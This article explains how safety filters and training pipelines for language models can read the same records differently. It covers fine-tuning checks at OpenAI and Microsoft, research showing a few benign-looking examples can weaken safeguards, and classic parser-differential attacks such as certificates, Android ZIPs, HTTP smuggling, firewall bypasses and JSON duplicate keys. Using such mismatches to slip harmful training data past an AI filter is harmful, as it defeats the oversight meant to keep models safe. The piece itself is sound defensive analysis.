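# Mismatches between how safety filters and training pipelines read the same data

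## How training data is checked and how it is turned into training examples

Developers of large language models usually run stored text through a safety filter before training on it. A safety filter is any automatic check that accepts, rejects or flags data for harmful content, such as a simple list of forbidden words or a second language model. The training pipeline, usually a separate program, converts the same stored records into the form the model learns from. The filter and the pipeline each prepare the records in their own way, and if the results differ, the filter can approve one text while the model learns from another. In software security, a case in which two programs interpret the same input differently is called a parser differential.

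### From stored text to a trained model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a developer trains a new model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, until the model is good at predicting how a text continues. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a far smaller set of examples, chosen to give it a particular skill or way of answering. Pretraining data is mostly documents, while fine-tuning data for a chatbot is mostly conversations between a user and an assistant.

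A fine-tuning service is a company that does the second stage of training for paying customers. The customer supplies examples, the company trains one of its own models on them, and the customer can then use the resulting model without receiving a copy of it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists the usual steps as building a dataset, uploading it, creating a training job and evaluating the new model. The dataset must be in JSONL, a plain-text format in which each line holds one complete record in JSON, a common notation for structured data. OpenAI accepts files with as few as ten lines but recommends starting with 50 good examples.

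Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks Customizing Foundation Models Fine Tuning* (2024) describes researchers who spent $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service and produced a model receptive to a wide range of harmful requests, including kinds they had not trained it on. The researchers also found that 10 to 100 examples that were not explicitly harmful, and that moderation tools did not flag, were enough to weaken the safeguards. Companies that sell fine-tuning therefore have good reason to check what customers upload, but also some reason to doubt that checking the text will be enough.

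Models process numbers, so tokenization first splits text into numbered units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. Model families use different token vocabularies, so the same sentence can become 12 tokens for one model and 15 for another.

Every model also has a context length, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. If a text is longer, software either drops the excess (truncation) or splits the text into pieces and processes them separately (chunking). The limit can depend on the task. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* lists a limit of 128,000 tokens for several models in ordinary use but 65,536 for a single training example.

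A conversation is stored as a list of messages, but a model takes in a single sequence. A program called the chat template joins the messages into one text and adds markers for roles and turns. Without these markers, the model could not reliably distinguish the end of the user's message from the start of the assistant's.

During training, the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The loss measures how wrong those predictions are, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Developers often use a loss mask to select which tokens count toward the loss. For example, a model meant to answer like the assistant has little need to learn to write the user's questions, so developers may mask those tokens. The model still reads masked tokens as context.

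A guard model is a safety filter that is a trained classifier or language model. OpenAI's free Moderation API, which developers can use to check content, runs on one. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced it as a model based on GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. The moderation model accepts text and images. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each of 13 categories of harm. Seven of the categories apply only to text.

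### One conversation, two paths

OpenAI's guide includes an example training record for a sarcastic chatbot named Marv. The record begins with a system message, a general instruction that comes before the conversation, which describes Marv as factual and sarcastic. The user asks for the capital of France, and Marv answers "Paris". When the user asks for more sarcasm, Marv replies, "Paris, as if everyone doesn't know that already." The record gives the first answer a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1, so the model learns only from the second.

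On disk this is a single line of JSON, with braces, quotation marks and field names such as "role" and "content". Neither the filter nor the model normally processes this raw line.

Commercial services do not publish the details of their safety filters, but the general order of steps is well known. The filter first extracts text, and someone has to decide which text to include. One filter might join the contents of all five messages, another might check each message separately, and a third might check only the assistant's replies and so miss the request for more sarcasm. The filter then cuts the text to a length it can handle or splits it into chunks, though Marv's conversation is short enough to process whole.

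If the filter is a language model, its software then places the extracted text in a prompt with instructions that describe the forbidden content and tell the model to judge the text. The software formats and tokenizes the combined text with the guard model's own template and tokenizer. A simple classifier needs no such prompt. The filter outputs a label or a set of scores, and a threshold turns the scores into a verdict. Marv is only rude about geography, so the filter accepts the record.

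The training pipeline starts again from the same line of JSON, and it takes more steps:

1. A parser reads the line and recovers the messages, their roles and their weights.
2. The chat template joins them into one text. A marker opens the system message, the description of Marv follows, another marker closes it, a further marker opens the user's turn, and so on to the end of the last reply. None of these markers exists in the stored file.
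3. The tokenizer converts the text into numbers. Each marker typically becomes one reserved token that ordinary text is not supposed to produce.
4. Truncation removes whatever exceeds the limit. OpenAI's service removes tokens from the end of the example.
5. The loss mask assigns each token a 1 or a 0. Here the sarcastic reply gets ones. The system message, the user's messages and the first "Paris" get zeros.
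6. The model predicts the tokens, and the pipeline computes the loss.

The usual formula for the last step is short. Write s₁, s₂, … for the tokens and mₜ for the mask value of the token at position t. Then

L = − Σ mₜ · log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model had given a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it had given one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Surprising tokens therefore pull hardest on the model. The first "Paris" adds nothing of its own, because its mask value is zero. It does appear to the right of the bar in every term for the sarcastic reply, so it still affects what the model learns.

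Some pipelines compute the mask before they truncate. Pretraining pipelines generally don't use a chat template, and they often join many documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length. Despite these differences, the general pattern holds. Before the model learns from Marv, the pipeline has added text that was never in the file and marked one reply as the text to imitate, without reference to what the filter checked.

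### When a verdict on the data protects the model

For a record x, let F(x) be the text the filter judges, after extraction and cutting. Let T(x) be what the model learns from, which is the token sequence after templating, tokenization and truncation, together with the loss mask. No step compares the two. A verdict on F(x) protects training only if everything harmful in T(x) is also visible in F(x).

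This condition allows F(x) to contain more than T(x). For example, a filter that reads a whole document satisfies the condition even if the trainer keeps only the first half. Such a filter will sometimes reject a record because of text that would never have been used in training, which is wasteful but not dangerous. The danger arises when T(x) contains something that is missing from F(x) or appears there only in a form the filter cannot interpret. The condition therefore requires content to be visible to the filter, not merely present in its input.

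Let F(x) be what the filter reads from a record x, and T(x) what the trainer uses. If two records a and b have F(a) = F(b), but T(a) is harmless and T(b) is harmful, the filter must accept both or reject both. A larger guard model or a stricter threshold cannot separate them, because the filter's input lacks the information that distinguishes them. The only remedy is to change what the filter reads or what the trainer uses.

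A filter can also fail by receiving the right text and misjudging it. OpenAI reports how well its moderation model ranks harmful text above harmless text, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.950 on sexual content, 0.673 on instructions for self-harm and 0.637 on threatening harassment. Better training can reduce these errors. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, though more training examples would not help a filter that never receives the harmful text.

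An engineer can tell the two failures apart by decoding T(x) back into text and running the filter on the result. The fault was in the reading if the filter now rejects a record it had accepted, and in the judgment if it still accepts a record that a person would reject. Some records will pass this test and still do harm. The second experiment in the Stanford brief shows this with examples whose wording contained nothing explicitly harmful.

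Coverage measures this gap as the share of the tokens used in training that the filter read. If Marv's conversation came to 60 tokens and the filter skipped 15 of them in the user's messages, coverage would be 75 percent. High coverage across a dataset can be misleading. In a file of 10,000 equally long records, a filter could miss 100 records entirely and still have 99 percent coverage, and Stanford HAI found that 10 to 100 examples were enough to weaken a model. Dilution among thousands of harmless records might reduce the effect, but it isn't a reliable safeguard.

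T also depends on the model being trained. Training a different model on the same file may change the tokenizer, the template and the length limit, which can change T(x). A verdict therefore applies to a record together with a particular pipeline. If a team approves a dataset once and reuses it two years later for a new model, the approval may be based on a reading that no longer applies.

### Where fine-tuning services put their checks

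Microsoft and OpenAI both run one check before training and another after it. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* gives the fuller public account and dates from when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models customers could tune. During the import job, before training starts, Microsoft automatically checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any of these exceeds a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories it found and does not charge for the job. Customers cannot change these thresholds, even if they have arranged different filter settings for the models they deploy.

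A customer ran into that last rule in February 2025. Ayala (2025) explained in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI) that the organization had permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models. Its fine-tuning job still failed because the data check flagged the examples its classifier needed. The error message in the post gives more detail than the documentation. It came from the preprocessing stage and concerned the validation file, a second set of records used to measure progress during training. It listed the figure 70 beside violence, presumably a count of lines, and included sample line numbers.

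Since each line holds one record, the check evidently works record by record, or at least reports its results that way. Within each line, it could read the raw JSON, the contents of the messages, or the conversation as the chat template would render it, and each of these would be a different F(x). Microsoft's page lists the categories and the consequences but gives no extraction rule or length limit. The service also keeps little that would later show which text was checked. Microsoft's *Data privacy*, with a change log that runs to October 2025, confirms that the safety evaluation of a tuned model logs only the final result, deployable or not deployable.

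OpenAI is most open about how it checks images. According to its guide *Vision fine-tuning*, the company scans images before training and excludes any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots). The service skips only the excluded image, whereas Microsoft's fails the whole job. The same guide gives an example of how much T(x) can differ from the stored file. If the customer sets an image's detail to "low", the service resizes it to 512 by 512 pixels and represents it with 85 tokens, whatever its original size.

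The most revealing public evidence about how text is checked is a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, in which a customer quotes the error message from a failed job. According to the message, OpenAI's moderation system blocked the file because it contained "too many examples" that violated the usage policies, or because it attempted to create outputs that did. The wording suggests that the service tolerates some flagged examples and blocks a file based on their total number. The customer had already run every training sample through the public Moderation API, which flagged none of them.

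The filters may disagree because the internal check uses another model or a stricter threshold, or because it weighs the file as a whole. It may also extract different text from the same lines, which would be a difference in F rather than in judgment. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct. OpenAI says its public moderation model is mainly meant to help developers protect their users, and does not mention fine-tuning files. The post is good evidence that two filters can disagree about one dataset, so a clean result on a customer's own machine proves little about the service's check. But it gives no evidence that OpenAI's filter and trainer read the file differently.

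The sample job record in OpenAI's guide includes a count of trained tokens. It has no field for how many of those tokens the filter read, so a customer could not work out the filter's coverage from it.

After training, OpenAI assesses the finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many evaluated examples in a category fail. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model for the same purpose. Because these tests examine the model trained on T(x), they can catch unsafe behavior even if an earlier check misread the data, but only if the tests provoke that behavior.

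### The closing of OpenAI's platform

OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning, according to its published timetable. On May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to create one. On July 2, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it too. The remaining active customers can still create jobs until January 6, 2027.

Models that customers have already tuned keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on January 14, 2027, along with their tuned versions. Anyone who tunes one of these four on the last possible day will have little more than a week to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity after the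 shutdown.

The public documentation of OpenAI's checks therefore describes a service near its end, and findings about it have mostly historical value. But other systems also have two paths. Microsoft still documents fine-tuning on its own platform, and anyone who trains a model with downloadable weights has to assemble both a filter and a pipeline, often from open-source libraries. The code of those libraries is public, so researchers can read it to determine F(x) and T(x) instead of guessing from error messages.

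## Parser differentials in software security

Security researchers have long compared how two programs interpret the same input. Typically one program, such as a firewall, checks the input, and another, such as a web server, acts on whatever passes. Each program has a parser, which turns raw input into a structure the rest of the code can use. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, lists disagreements between parsers, or parser differentials, as one of two common patterns in input-handling bugs. The other is a check too weak for what the program assumes about its input. The best-documented parser differentials involve certificates, phones and web servers. These cases show how a check and the program behind it come to disagree, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in training pipelines.

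### From certificates to language-theoretic security

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic for attacks. Traffic travels in packets, which both the system and the computer it protects must reassemble. In 1998 Ptacek and Newsham showed that an attacker could craft traffic that the two machines would reassemble into different contents. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues credit this work with opening the line of research. They argue that a monitor that doesn't match its target adds security only by luck, and can reduce it by giving people a false expectation of safety.

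The study that made the idea famous, *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009), examined the certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached the right website. A company called a certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a site's name, then signs a certificate for it in a format called X.509. The certificate can contain many fields, but the authority can verify only the common name, which holds the site's address. The study found that three widely used libraries handled certificates with more than one common name differently. OpenSSL returned only the first name, Internet Explorer's library accepted every name, and Firefox's accepted only the last.

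An attacker could therefore list their own site first and a bank's site second. An authority that relied on OpenSSL would read the first name, confirm that the applicant owned it, and sign the certificate. Internet Explorer would then accept the certificate for the bank's site as well. The authority was acting as a filter, and its decision was correct for the name it had read.

The same researchers generalized their method into comparing the parse trees that two implementations of a format produce from the same input. A parse tree records how a parser divided the input and which rule it applied to each piece. Any difference between the trees points to a possible vulnerability. Sassaman and Patterson's later article explains that differences in X.509 were to be expected. The specification of its underlying notation does not lend itself to generating a parser automatically, so programmers had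 written their parsers by hand.

That diagnosis became the basis of language-theoretic security, or LangSec. Its advocates treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, and they want developers to write down its grammar and generate the parser from it. Where security depends on two parsers agreeing, they advise designers to choose a format simple enough for someone to check that they agree. Sergey Bratus, who helped found the movement, said in *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020) that understanding the significance of parser differentials had taken almost a decade.

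### Eight root causes

In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith went beyond certificates and sorted 18 examples from many formats by root cause. They picked bugs whose cause they could establish from public information, so the survey shows the variety of causes but not how common each one is. They also note that one bug can have several causes.

The simplest cause is a programming error. In 2020 the researcher Siguza reported that several XML parsers in Apple's iOS accepted the same malformed comment marker. One treated it as the start of a comment, while another counted one of its characters twice and treated it as a complete comment. As a result, one parser skipped text that the other used. This was useful to an attacker because iOS stores permissions in XML.

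Parsers can also differ in which character they treat as the end of a field. A security warning in 2000 described a web shop program that checked that the name of a requested file ended in "html". The function that opened the file stopped reading the name at a null character in the middle, so it opened a different file that was supposed to be off limits.

A higher-order differential is a disagreement between parsers over one format that causes harm in another. Zoom's chat system passed messages through two XML parsers, one on the server and one in the recipient's app. Both accepted an invalid character code, which one parser read as a single three-byte character and the other as three one-byte characters. If an XML tag boundary fell within those bytes, the server read one message and the recipient's app read two.

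Many programs convert equivalent inputs to a single representation, called a canonical form. For example, browsers put domain names in lower case. Programs with different conversion rules can produce different canonical forms of the same input. In F5 network equipment, a front server kept a semicolon and the text after it in a web address, while the server behind it deleted everything from the semicolon up to the next slash, so the back server fetched a different address from the one the front server had checked against its rules.

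Ali and Smith's fifth cause is a parser that ignores something meaningful. GitLab's front server was supposed to rewrite every request of a certain type before passing it on. The back server accepted a header that changed a request's type, but the front server ignored that header. A request could therefore arrive as a different type, pass through the front server without being rewritten, and become the restricted type on the back server. Both servers parsed the request identically, so comparing their parse trees would have shown no difference.

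Some inputs are valid but have no settled meaning. If a web address gives the parameter "foo" the value 1 and then the value 123, Go's standard library returns 1 and the web framework Django returns 123. JSON has the same ambiguity with repeated keys. Go and Django both document their behavior, so neither has a bug that its own tests would catch, and the differential exists only in a system that uses both.

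In another group of cases, the second parser is a person. Boucher and Anderson showed that Unicode characters that switch text between left-to-right and right-to-left can make source code look harmless to a reviewer while the compiler reads something else. Anyone who reviews training data in a viewer can be misled in the same way.

The last cause is an unclear specification. Three separate standards, for email, domain names and host names, determine whether the part of an email address after the @ sign may contain an underscore. Some email parsers reject the underscore, and others, including the one in Python's standard library, accept it. Programmers on public forums disagree about which behavior is correct.

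### A signature check that read the wrong bytes

An Android app is packaged as a ZIP archive. The developer signs its contents, and the phone verifies the signature before installing the app, so that nobody can alter it on the way. In 2013, the phone used Java code to verify the files and separate C++ code to extract them for installation. Freeman (2013), in *Android Bug Superior to Master Key*, describes in detail how the two programs came to read different bytes.

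Within the archive, each file begins with a header of fixed size. The file's name follows, then an optional "extra" field for extensions of the format, and finally the data. The name and the extra field vary in length, so the header states how long they are. A sequel, *Yet Another Android Master Key Bug*, gives the sum by which the C++ code found the data:

start of data = start of header + length of header + length of name + length of extra field

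The header stores the length of the extra field in 16 bits. The C++ code correctly read the length as an unsigned number, which can range from 0 to 65,535. The Java code read it as a signed number, so any length above 32,767 became negative, with 65,536 subtracted from its true value. This made no difference for ordinary packages, because their extra fields are short and values up to 32,767 are the same in both readings.

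Suppose an attacker sets the length to 65,533, and a 30-byte header starts at byte 1,000 of the package. The file is "classes.dex", which holds the app's program code and has an 11-character name. The name therefore ends at byte 1,041, and the two calculations differ from that point on.

| | Java verifier | C++ installer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the extra field | 65,533 − 65,536 = −3 | 65,533 |
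| Start of the data | 1,041 − 3 = 1,038 | 1,041 + 65,533 = 66,574 |
| What is there | the developer's original code | the attacker's code |

The verifier moved three bytes backward, into the end of the file's name. Those bytes spell "dex", and by coincidence every file of that type begins with the same three letters. The verifier therefore read a complete, genuine file starting inside its own name, and the signature matched. The installer skipped all of it as an extra field and installed what came next.

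In the notation of the previous section, F(x) was the data at byte 1,038 and T(x) was the data at byte 66,574. The cryptography worked correctly, so a stronger signature scheme would also have accepted the package.

The first published attack made the mismatch look less serious than it was. The original file had to fit into the 64 kilobytes of the extra field, and the replacement had to be exactly as long as the original. These limits gave early commentators some reassurance. A writer at the security company Sophos checked the 96 packages on his own phone and found that 75 could not be attacked this way. Freeman then pointed out that Google's programmers had made the same mistake again in the code that read the archive's index. This second mistake let the two programs follow separate lists of files through a single package, which removed most of the restrictions.

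Google had rewritten the ZIP code in Java to save memory, and the rewritten version at first handled these numbers correctly. In late 2010 a programmer introduced the bug while fixing an unrelated problem with signed numbers in checksums. When Freeman tried the attack on Android 2.3, an older version, the phone detected the tampering, so the two programs had agreed until the fix to one of them. Talos, a security research group, later found a non-malicious app that used the flaw to give owners of a Kobo tablet full control of their device.

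### Files that are valid in two formats

The ZIP format also helps to explain polyglot files, which are valid in two or more formats at once. A program that opens a ZIP archive scans backward from the end of the file to find the record that points to the archive's index, because a comment of variable length may follow that record. The file can therefore begin with other data. For many image formats, a viewer recognizes the format by its opening bytes, draws the picture and ignores anything left over. A file that starts with a picture and ends with an archive can therefore open in both programs.

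Scanners often identify a file's type first and then run the checks for that type. If a file is both a valid picture and a valid archive, a scanner that matches the picture format first and stops there will never open the archive. It won't report an error, because the picture is fine. Testing each file against every known format would reveal the archive, but would also flag legitimate files such as self-extracting archives, which are both programs and ZIP files by design.

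Freeman describes a related weakness in Google's early Android system updates, though in this case both readings were ZIP archives. Google signed the whole update file, put the signature in the comment at the end, and stored the signature's size after it. The verifier used this size to determine which part of the file was signed. To unpack the file, an ordinary ZIP library scanned backward for an index. An attacker could overstate the signature's size to make room for a second, tiny archive, which the library found but the verifier did not treat as content. People used this weakness to take control of the Motorola Droid phone.

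Polyglots probably matter less for fine-tuning files than for pretraining data, because a strict JSON parser will reject a line with foreign bytes in it. Pretraining data partly comes from PDFs and other complex files, and a program must identify each file's format before anyone can extract or check its text.

### What mathematics can settle

For some formats, mathematicians know how to prove, at least in theory, that a filter and a training pipeline read every possible input the same way.

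A grammar is a set of rules that generates all the valid inputs of a format. Take two small grammars for subtraction, where n is any number and the vertical bar separates alternatives:

G: S → S − n | n

H: S → n − S | n

G and H generate exactly the same expressions, including 8 − 3 − 2. But G groups this one as (8 − 3) − 2, which is 3, and H groups it as 8 − (3 − 2), which is 7. Grammars that accept the same inputs are weakly equivalent. If they also assign the same parse trees, they are strongly equivalent. G and H are only weakly equivalent, so a filter built on one would read some expressions differently from a program built on the other.

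G and H are context-free, meaning that a rule applies to a symbol regardless of what surrounds it. Such grammars can describe nesting, such as brackets within brackets. Some are also deterministic, so a parser with a stack, a simple kind of memory, can read the input from left to right without guessing which rule comes next. Many questions about grammars are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, and Ali and Smith together show that decidability follows an odd pattern for context-free grammars.

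| Question about two grammars | Any context-free grammars | Deterministic ones |
|---|---|---|
| Do they accept the same inputs? | undecidable | decidable |
| Does one accept everything the other accepts? | undecidable | undecidable |
| Do they accept the same inputs with the same parse trees? | decidable | decidable |

Mathematicians established the "decidable" in the first row only in 1997. The result in the third row is older, from a 1968 paper by Paull and Unger. This seems paradoxical, because the third row's condition is stricter than the first's and yet easier to check. The method is to put square brackets around the right-hand side of every rule, so that G becomes S → [S − n] | [n]. For 8 − 3 − 2, G now produces [[[8] − 3] − 2] and H produces [8 − [3 − [2]]]. The brackets show the tree's structure, so two grammars assign the same trees exactly when their bracketed versions accept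 the same strings. Bracketed grammars are always deterministic, and it is decidable whether two deterministic grammars accept the same strings.

Ali and Smith argue that security researchers have focused too much on the first row, since parser differentials belong to the third. A developer might settle for knowing that the filter can parse every file the trainer can, even if the filter also accepts others. The second row shows that no general procedure can establish this, even for deterministic grammars.

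Real programs rarely come with a grammar to test. Ali and Smith found that programmers often scatter parsing and checking throughout the code, so no complete parse tree ever exists. One program they examined "parsed" its input by searching it for a keyword with grep, a standard text-search tool. A grammar written for the official format would not cover many of the 18 examples, because the trouble came from inputs that the format forbids but both programs accepted.

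Length fields are another obstacle. According to Sassaman and colleagues, a grammar is at least context-sensitive if a number in one part of the input determines the structure of another part. Context-sensitive grammars are more powerful than context-free grammars, and the results in the table do not extend to them. Most network protocols and many file formats have length fields, and the Android bug was a misreading of one.

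Even a proof of strong equivalence would miss the GitLab bug, where the parse trees were the same and only the meaning differed. The same gap exists even in JSON, which the LangSec researchers praise as close to their ideal for exchanging complex data because its grammar is context-free and no stronger. That grammar does not specify which of two repeated keys should count. A proof about parse trees would also not cover conversions after parsing, such as F5's conversion of web addresses. Most of the work in a training pipeline happens after parsing, because the template, the tokenizer, truncation and the loss mask all operate on records that the JSON parser has already read correctly.

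The remaining option is testing. Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, is very good at finding crashes. But a parser differential causes no crash, and in 2020 Bratus told Farrow that researchers still lacked effective ways to fuzz for one. A year later Jabiyev and colleagues published T-Reqs, a fuzzer that generates web requests from a grammar and compares how different servers handle them. Such tools have since found many differentials. As Ali and Smith caution, these tools cannot show that none remain, and they find only the kinds of difference their designers thought to compare.

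### Where one message ends and the next begins

Two programs can read the same bytes of a long input and still split it in different places. HTTP request smuggling is the most thoroughly studied example. Browsers use the HTTP protocol to request pages from websites. A large site usually has a front server, which receives and checks requests, and a back server, which answers them. To save time, the front server sends requests from many visitors one after another over a single connection. In *HTTP/1.1 Must Die*, Kettle identifies the lack of any delimiter between these requests as the basic flaw of HTTP/1.1, the older version of the protocol. Each server has to work out for itself where a request ends, and the protocol offers more than one way to declare a request's length.

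Suppose a request declares two different lengths for its body, 50 bytes and 20 bytes. The front server uses the 50-byte length, checks the whole body as part of a single request, and forwards everything. The back server uses the 20-byte length, so it treats the remaining 30 bytes as the start of the next request. That next request may well come from another visitor, in which case the attacker's 30 bytes become its opening. The front server inspected those 30 bytes, but as inert content rather than as the instructions the back server processes.

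Linhart, Klein, Heled and Orrin first documented the attack in 2005. The security field then dismissed it for more than a decade, according to *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026). Kettle revived it in 2019 and used it twice to compromise PayPal's login page. The current HTTP/1.1 standard specifies which declaration takes priority when a message contains both, and that servers should treat such a message as suspect. But some servers predate the rule, and others accept malformed declarations that neighboring servers ignore.

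HTTP/2, the successor to HTTP/1.1, has a single built-in length for each message, which Kettle says almost eliminates the attack. But many front servers accept HTTP/2 from visitors and translate it to HTTP/1.1 for the back server. Kettle considers this worse than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because the translation adds one more way of stating a length.

Kettle's paper argues that the problem persisted in 2025 even though it appeared solved. Firewalls could recognize the requests that researchers send to test for the flaw, so standard tests came back clean on sites that were still vulnerable. Kettle and collaborators instead used a tool that searched for the underlying mismatch between servers, and they earned more than $200,000 in rewards for reported bugs in two weeks. Another researcher, Wannes Verwimp, accidentally found a mismatch inside the network of Cloudflare, a company that relays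 traffic for a large share of the web. It exposed more than 24 million websites to takeover, and Cloudflare fixed it within hours. Kettle concludes that patching individual servers will never be enough and that connections between servers should move to HTTP/2. Kettle works for a company that sells web security tools, but six years of repeated discoveries support the argument.

Alpay and Alpay prove that parsers in their model can disagree about where a message ends only if the message marks its end in two ways. If a message has no marking, every parser treats its body as empty. If it has only a declared length, every parser uses that length. If it has only the other standard marking, every parser recognizes it and stops at the same place.

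The result depends on the model's assumption that all parsers recognize a standard marking, and some servers in Kettle's cases do not. In one type of attack, the message contains a single, slightly malformed length declaration. The front server does not recognize it and treats the body as empty, while the back server accepts it. The theorem still gives designers a good reason to mark each boundary in only one way, provided that tests confirm that every program in the chain recognizes the mark.

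Alpay and Alpay also prove that the order of the components matters. In their example, one component flags messages with ambiguous boundaries, and another raises an alarm if it finds a parsing discrepancy in a message that is already flagged. In that order, the system rejects a message with both problems. If the components are swapped, the message gets through because the alarm component runs before the flag is set. A team that cleans its training data must similarly choose whether to run the filter before or after the cleaning.

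### How often web firewalls misread requests

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those that contain an attack, such as a fragment of database code typed into a form. A software framework behind the firewall then parses the same request again and passes the contents to the website. This arrangement is perhaps the closest in software security to a safety filter in front of a training pipeline. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the two parsers disagree.

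Akhavani and colleagues tested firewalls with simple, well-known attacks that every firewall in the study had blocked in preliminary tests. People who try to evade a firewall usually disguise the attack itself, but the researchers left the attacks unchanged. They used a modified version of T-Reqs to alter only the structure around each attack, for example by removing a line break or adding a stray character to a header. Since the firewalls' rules already recognized these attacks, a firewall that let an altered request through must have failed to find or read the part containing the attack.

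The team tested five firewalls (Amazon's, Cloudflare's, Google's, Microsoft's and the open-source ModSecurity) in front of popular frameworks such as Flask, Express and Spring Boot. The requests used three formats: JSON, XML and multipart, which websites use for forms and file uploads. A request counted as a bypass only if it passed the firewall and the framework recovered the attack intact. The second condition was needed because most firewalls let through requests they cannot parse. Without it, the team would have counted more than half of all altered requests as bypasses, including many that no framework could read either.

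Akhavani and colleagues found 1,207 distinct bypasses from 373,670 requests, after discarding those with superfluous alterations. JSON accounted for 557, multipart for 351 and XML for 299. They counted each combination of firewall and framework separately, so the number of underlying tricks is much smaller. They sorted the bypasses into 24 classes. Every framework was open to at least one bypass, as were all of the five firewalls except Amazon's. In one typical case, a multipart request declared two different separators between its parts. The firewall used one and found a harmless form field. The framework followed a little-used provision of the standards, used the other separator, and found the attack.

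JSON ranked first, so its apparent simplicity does not prevent parsers from misreading it, though its total also depends on which alterations the fuzzer tried and how many frameworks accepted each format.

Attackers may even be able to choose the format of a request. Akhavani and colleagues collected 100 "forgot password" pages from popular websites and examined about half, excluding the others for practical reasons. More than two-thirds of the pages they examined sent data in an older, simpler format that the study had not attacked. When the researchers converted such requests to multipart, more than 90 percent of the sites accepted them. The sample is small and covers one kind of page, but it suggests that a site can be exposed through a format its own pages never use.

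Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft and the ModSecurity project all acknowledged the findings, and Google paid a reward. As a remedy, Akhavani and colleagues built HTTP-Normalizer, a program that sits in front of the firewall. It parses each multipart request strictly according to the published grammar and rejects any that don't conform. It rewrites conforming requests from their parsed contents in one standard form, with no optional or obsolete parts. The firewall and the framework both receive this rewritten version, so there are far fewer ways for them to parse it differently.

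The team tried the normalizer on 63 bypasses from all 12 multipart classes. It rejected 55 and rewrote 8, and Cloudflare's firewall blocked all 8 rewritten requests. It also accepted a set of valid requests from the test suites of three other projects. These results are encouraging but narrow, because the team already knew the 63 bypasses and did not run its fuzzer against the normalizer. The normalizer also does not yet handle JSON or XML.

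Strict parsing can also break compatibility with old software. Amazon's firewall withstood every request in the study, but Kettle found that Amazon's load balancer, a front server that distributes traffic, parsed malformed headers differently from Microsoft's web server. Amazon already knew this and had decided to keep the default because some very old programs still send such headers and a stricter parser would reject their requests. Customers who want strict parsing have to turn it on themselves.

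## Which files and fields of a record each component reads

Before tokenization, the filter and the training pipeline each select which files to open and which fields of a record to read. Their selections can differ even if every parser works correctly. Suppose each record contains a question, an answer, and a "notes" field with comments from annotators. An engineer sets the filter to read the question and the answer. Later, a colleague finds that the notes improve results and changes the training configuration to include them. No program reports an error, but the model now trains on text that the filter never reads.

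Comparing the two configurations would reveal this mismatch. It would not help when both components ask for the same field and receive different text.

### Repeated keys in JSON

A JSON object is a collection of named values, and the grammar allows the same name, or key, to appear twice. In the current internet standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, Bray (2017) wrote that names "SHOULD be unique", where "SHOULD" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. Bray noted that many parsers keep the last value of a repeated key, others report an error, and some return every value.

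The JSON standard is loose about repeated keys mostly for historical reasons. *JSON Lesson* (2013) compared three definitions of JSON then in use. The json.org website didn't mention repeated keys, the internet standard of the time recommended against them, and the JavaScript standard required parsers to overwrite earlier values with later ones. In *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013), Crockford, who created JSON, wrote that in a perfect world the recommendation would become a requirement, "but we can't". As a compromise, he suggested that parsers should reject repeated keys, and that any parser that accepted them must use the last value. The current standard contains no such rule.

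Bishop Fox's *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities*, a security company's survey of 49 parsers, suggests this was because the committee did not want to break parsers older than the standard. Some developers repeated keys on purpose, putting a description of the field first and its real value second. The wording still causes confusion. In October 2025, Fótyék (2025) reported in *RFC Errata* that it contradicts a parallel standard, ECMA-404, which does not restrict names at all. The reviewer rejected the report the next day.

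A harmless training record shows the effect:

`{"id": 7, "text": "Basalt is a volcanic rock.", "text": "Herons eat fish."}`

| What the parser does | What a program gets when it asks for "text" |
|---|---|
| Keeps the first value | Basalt is a volcanic rock. |
| Keeps the last value | Herons eat fish. |
| Returns all pairs | Both sentences, and the program must choose |
| Rejects repeated keys | An error |

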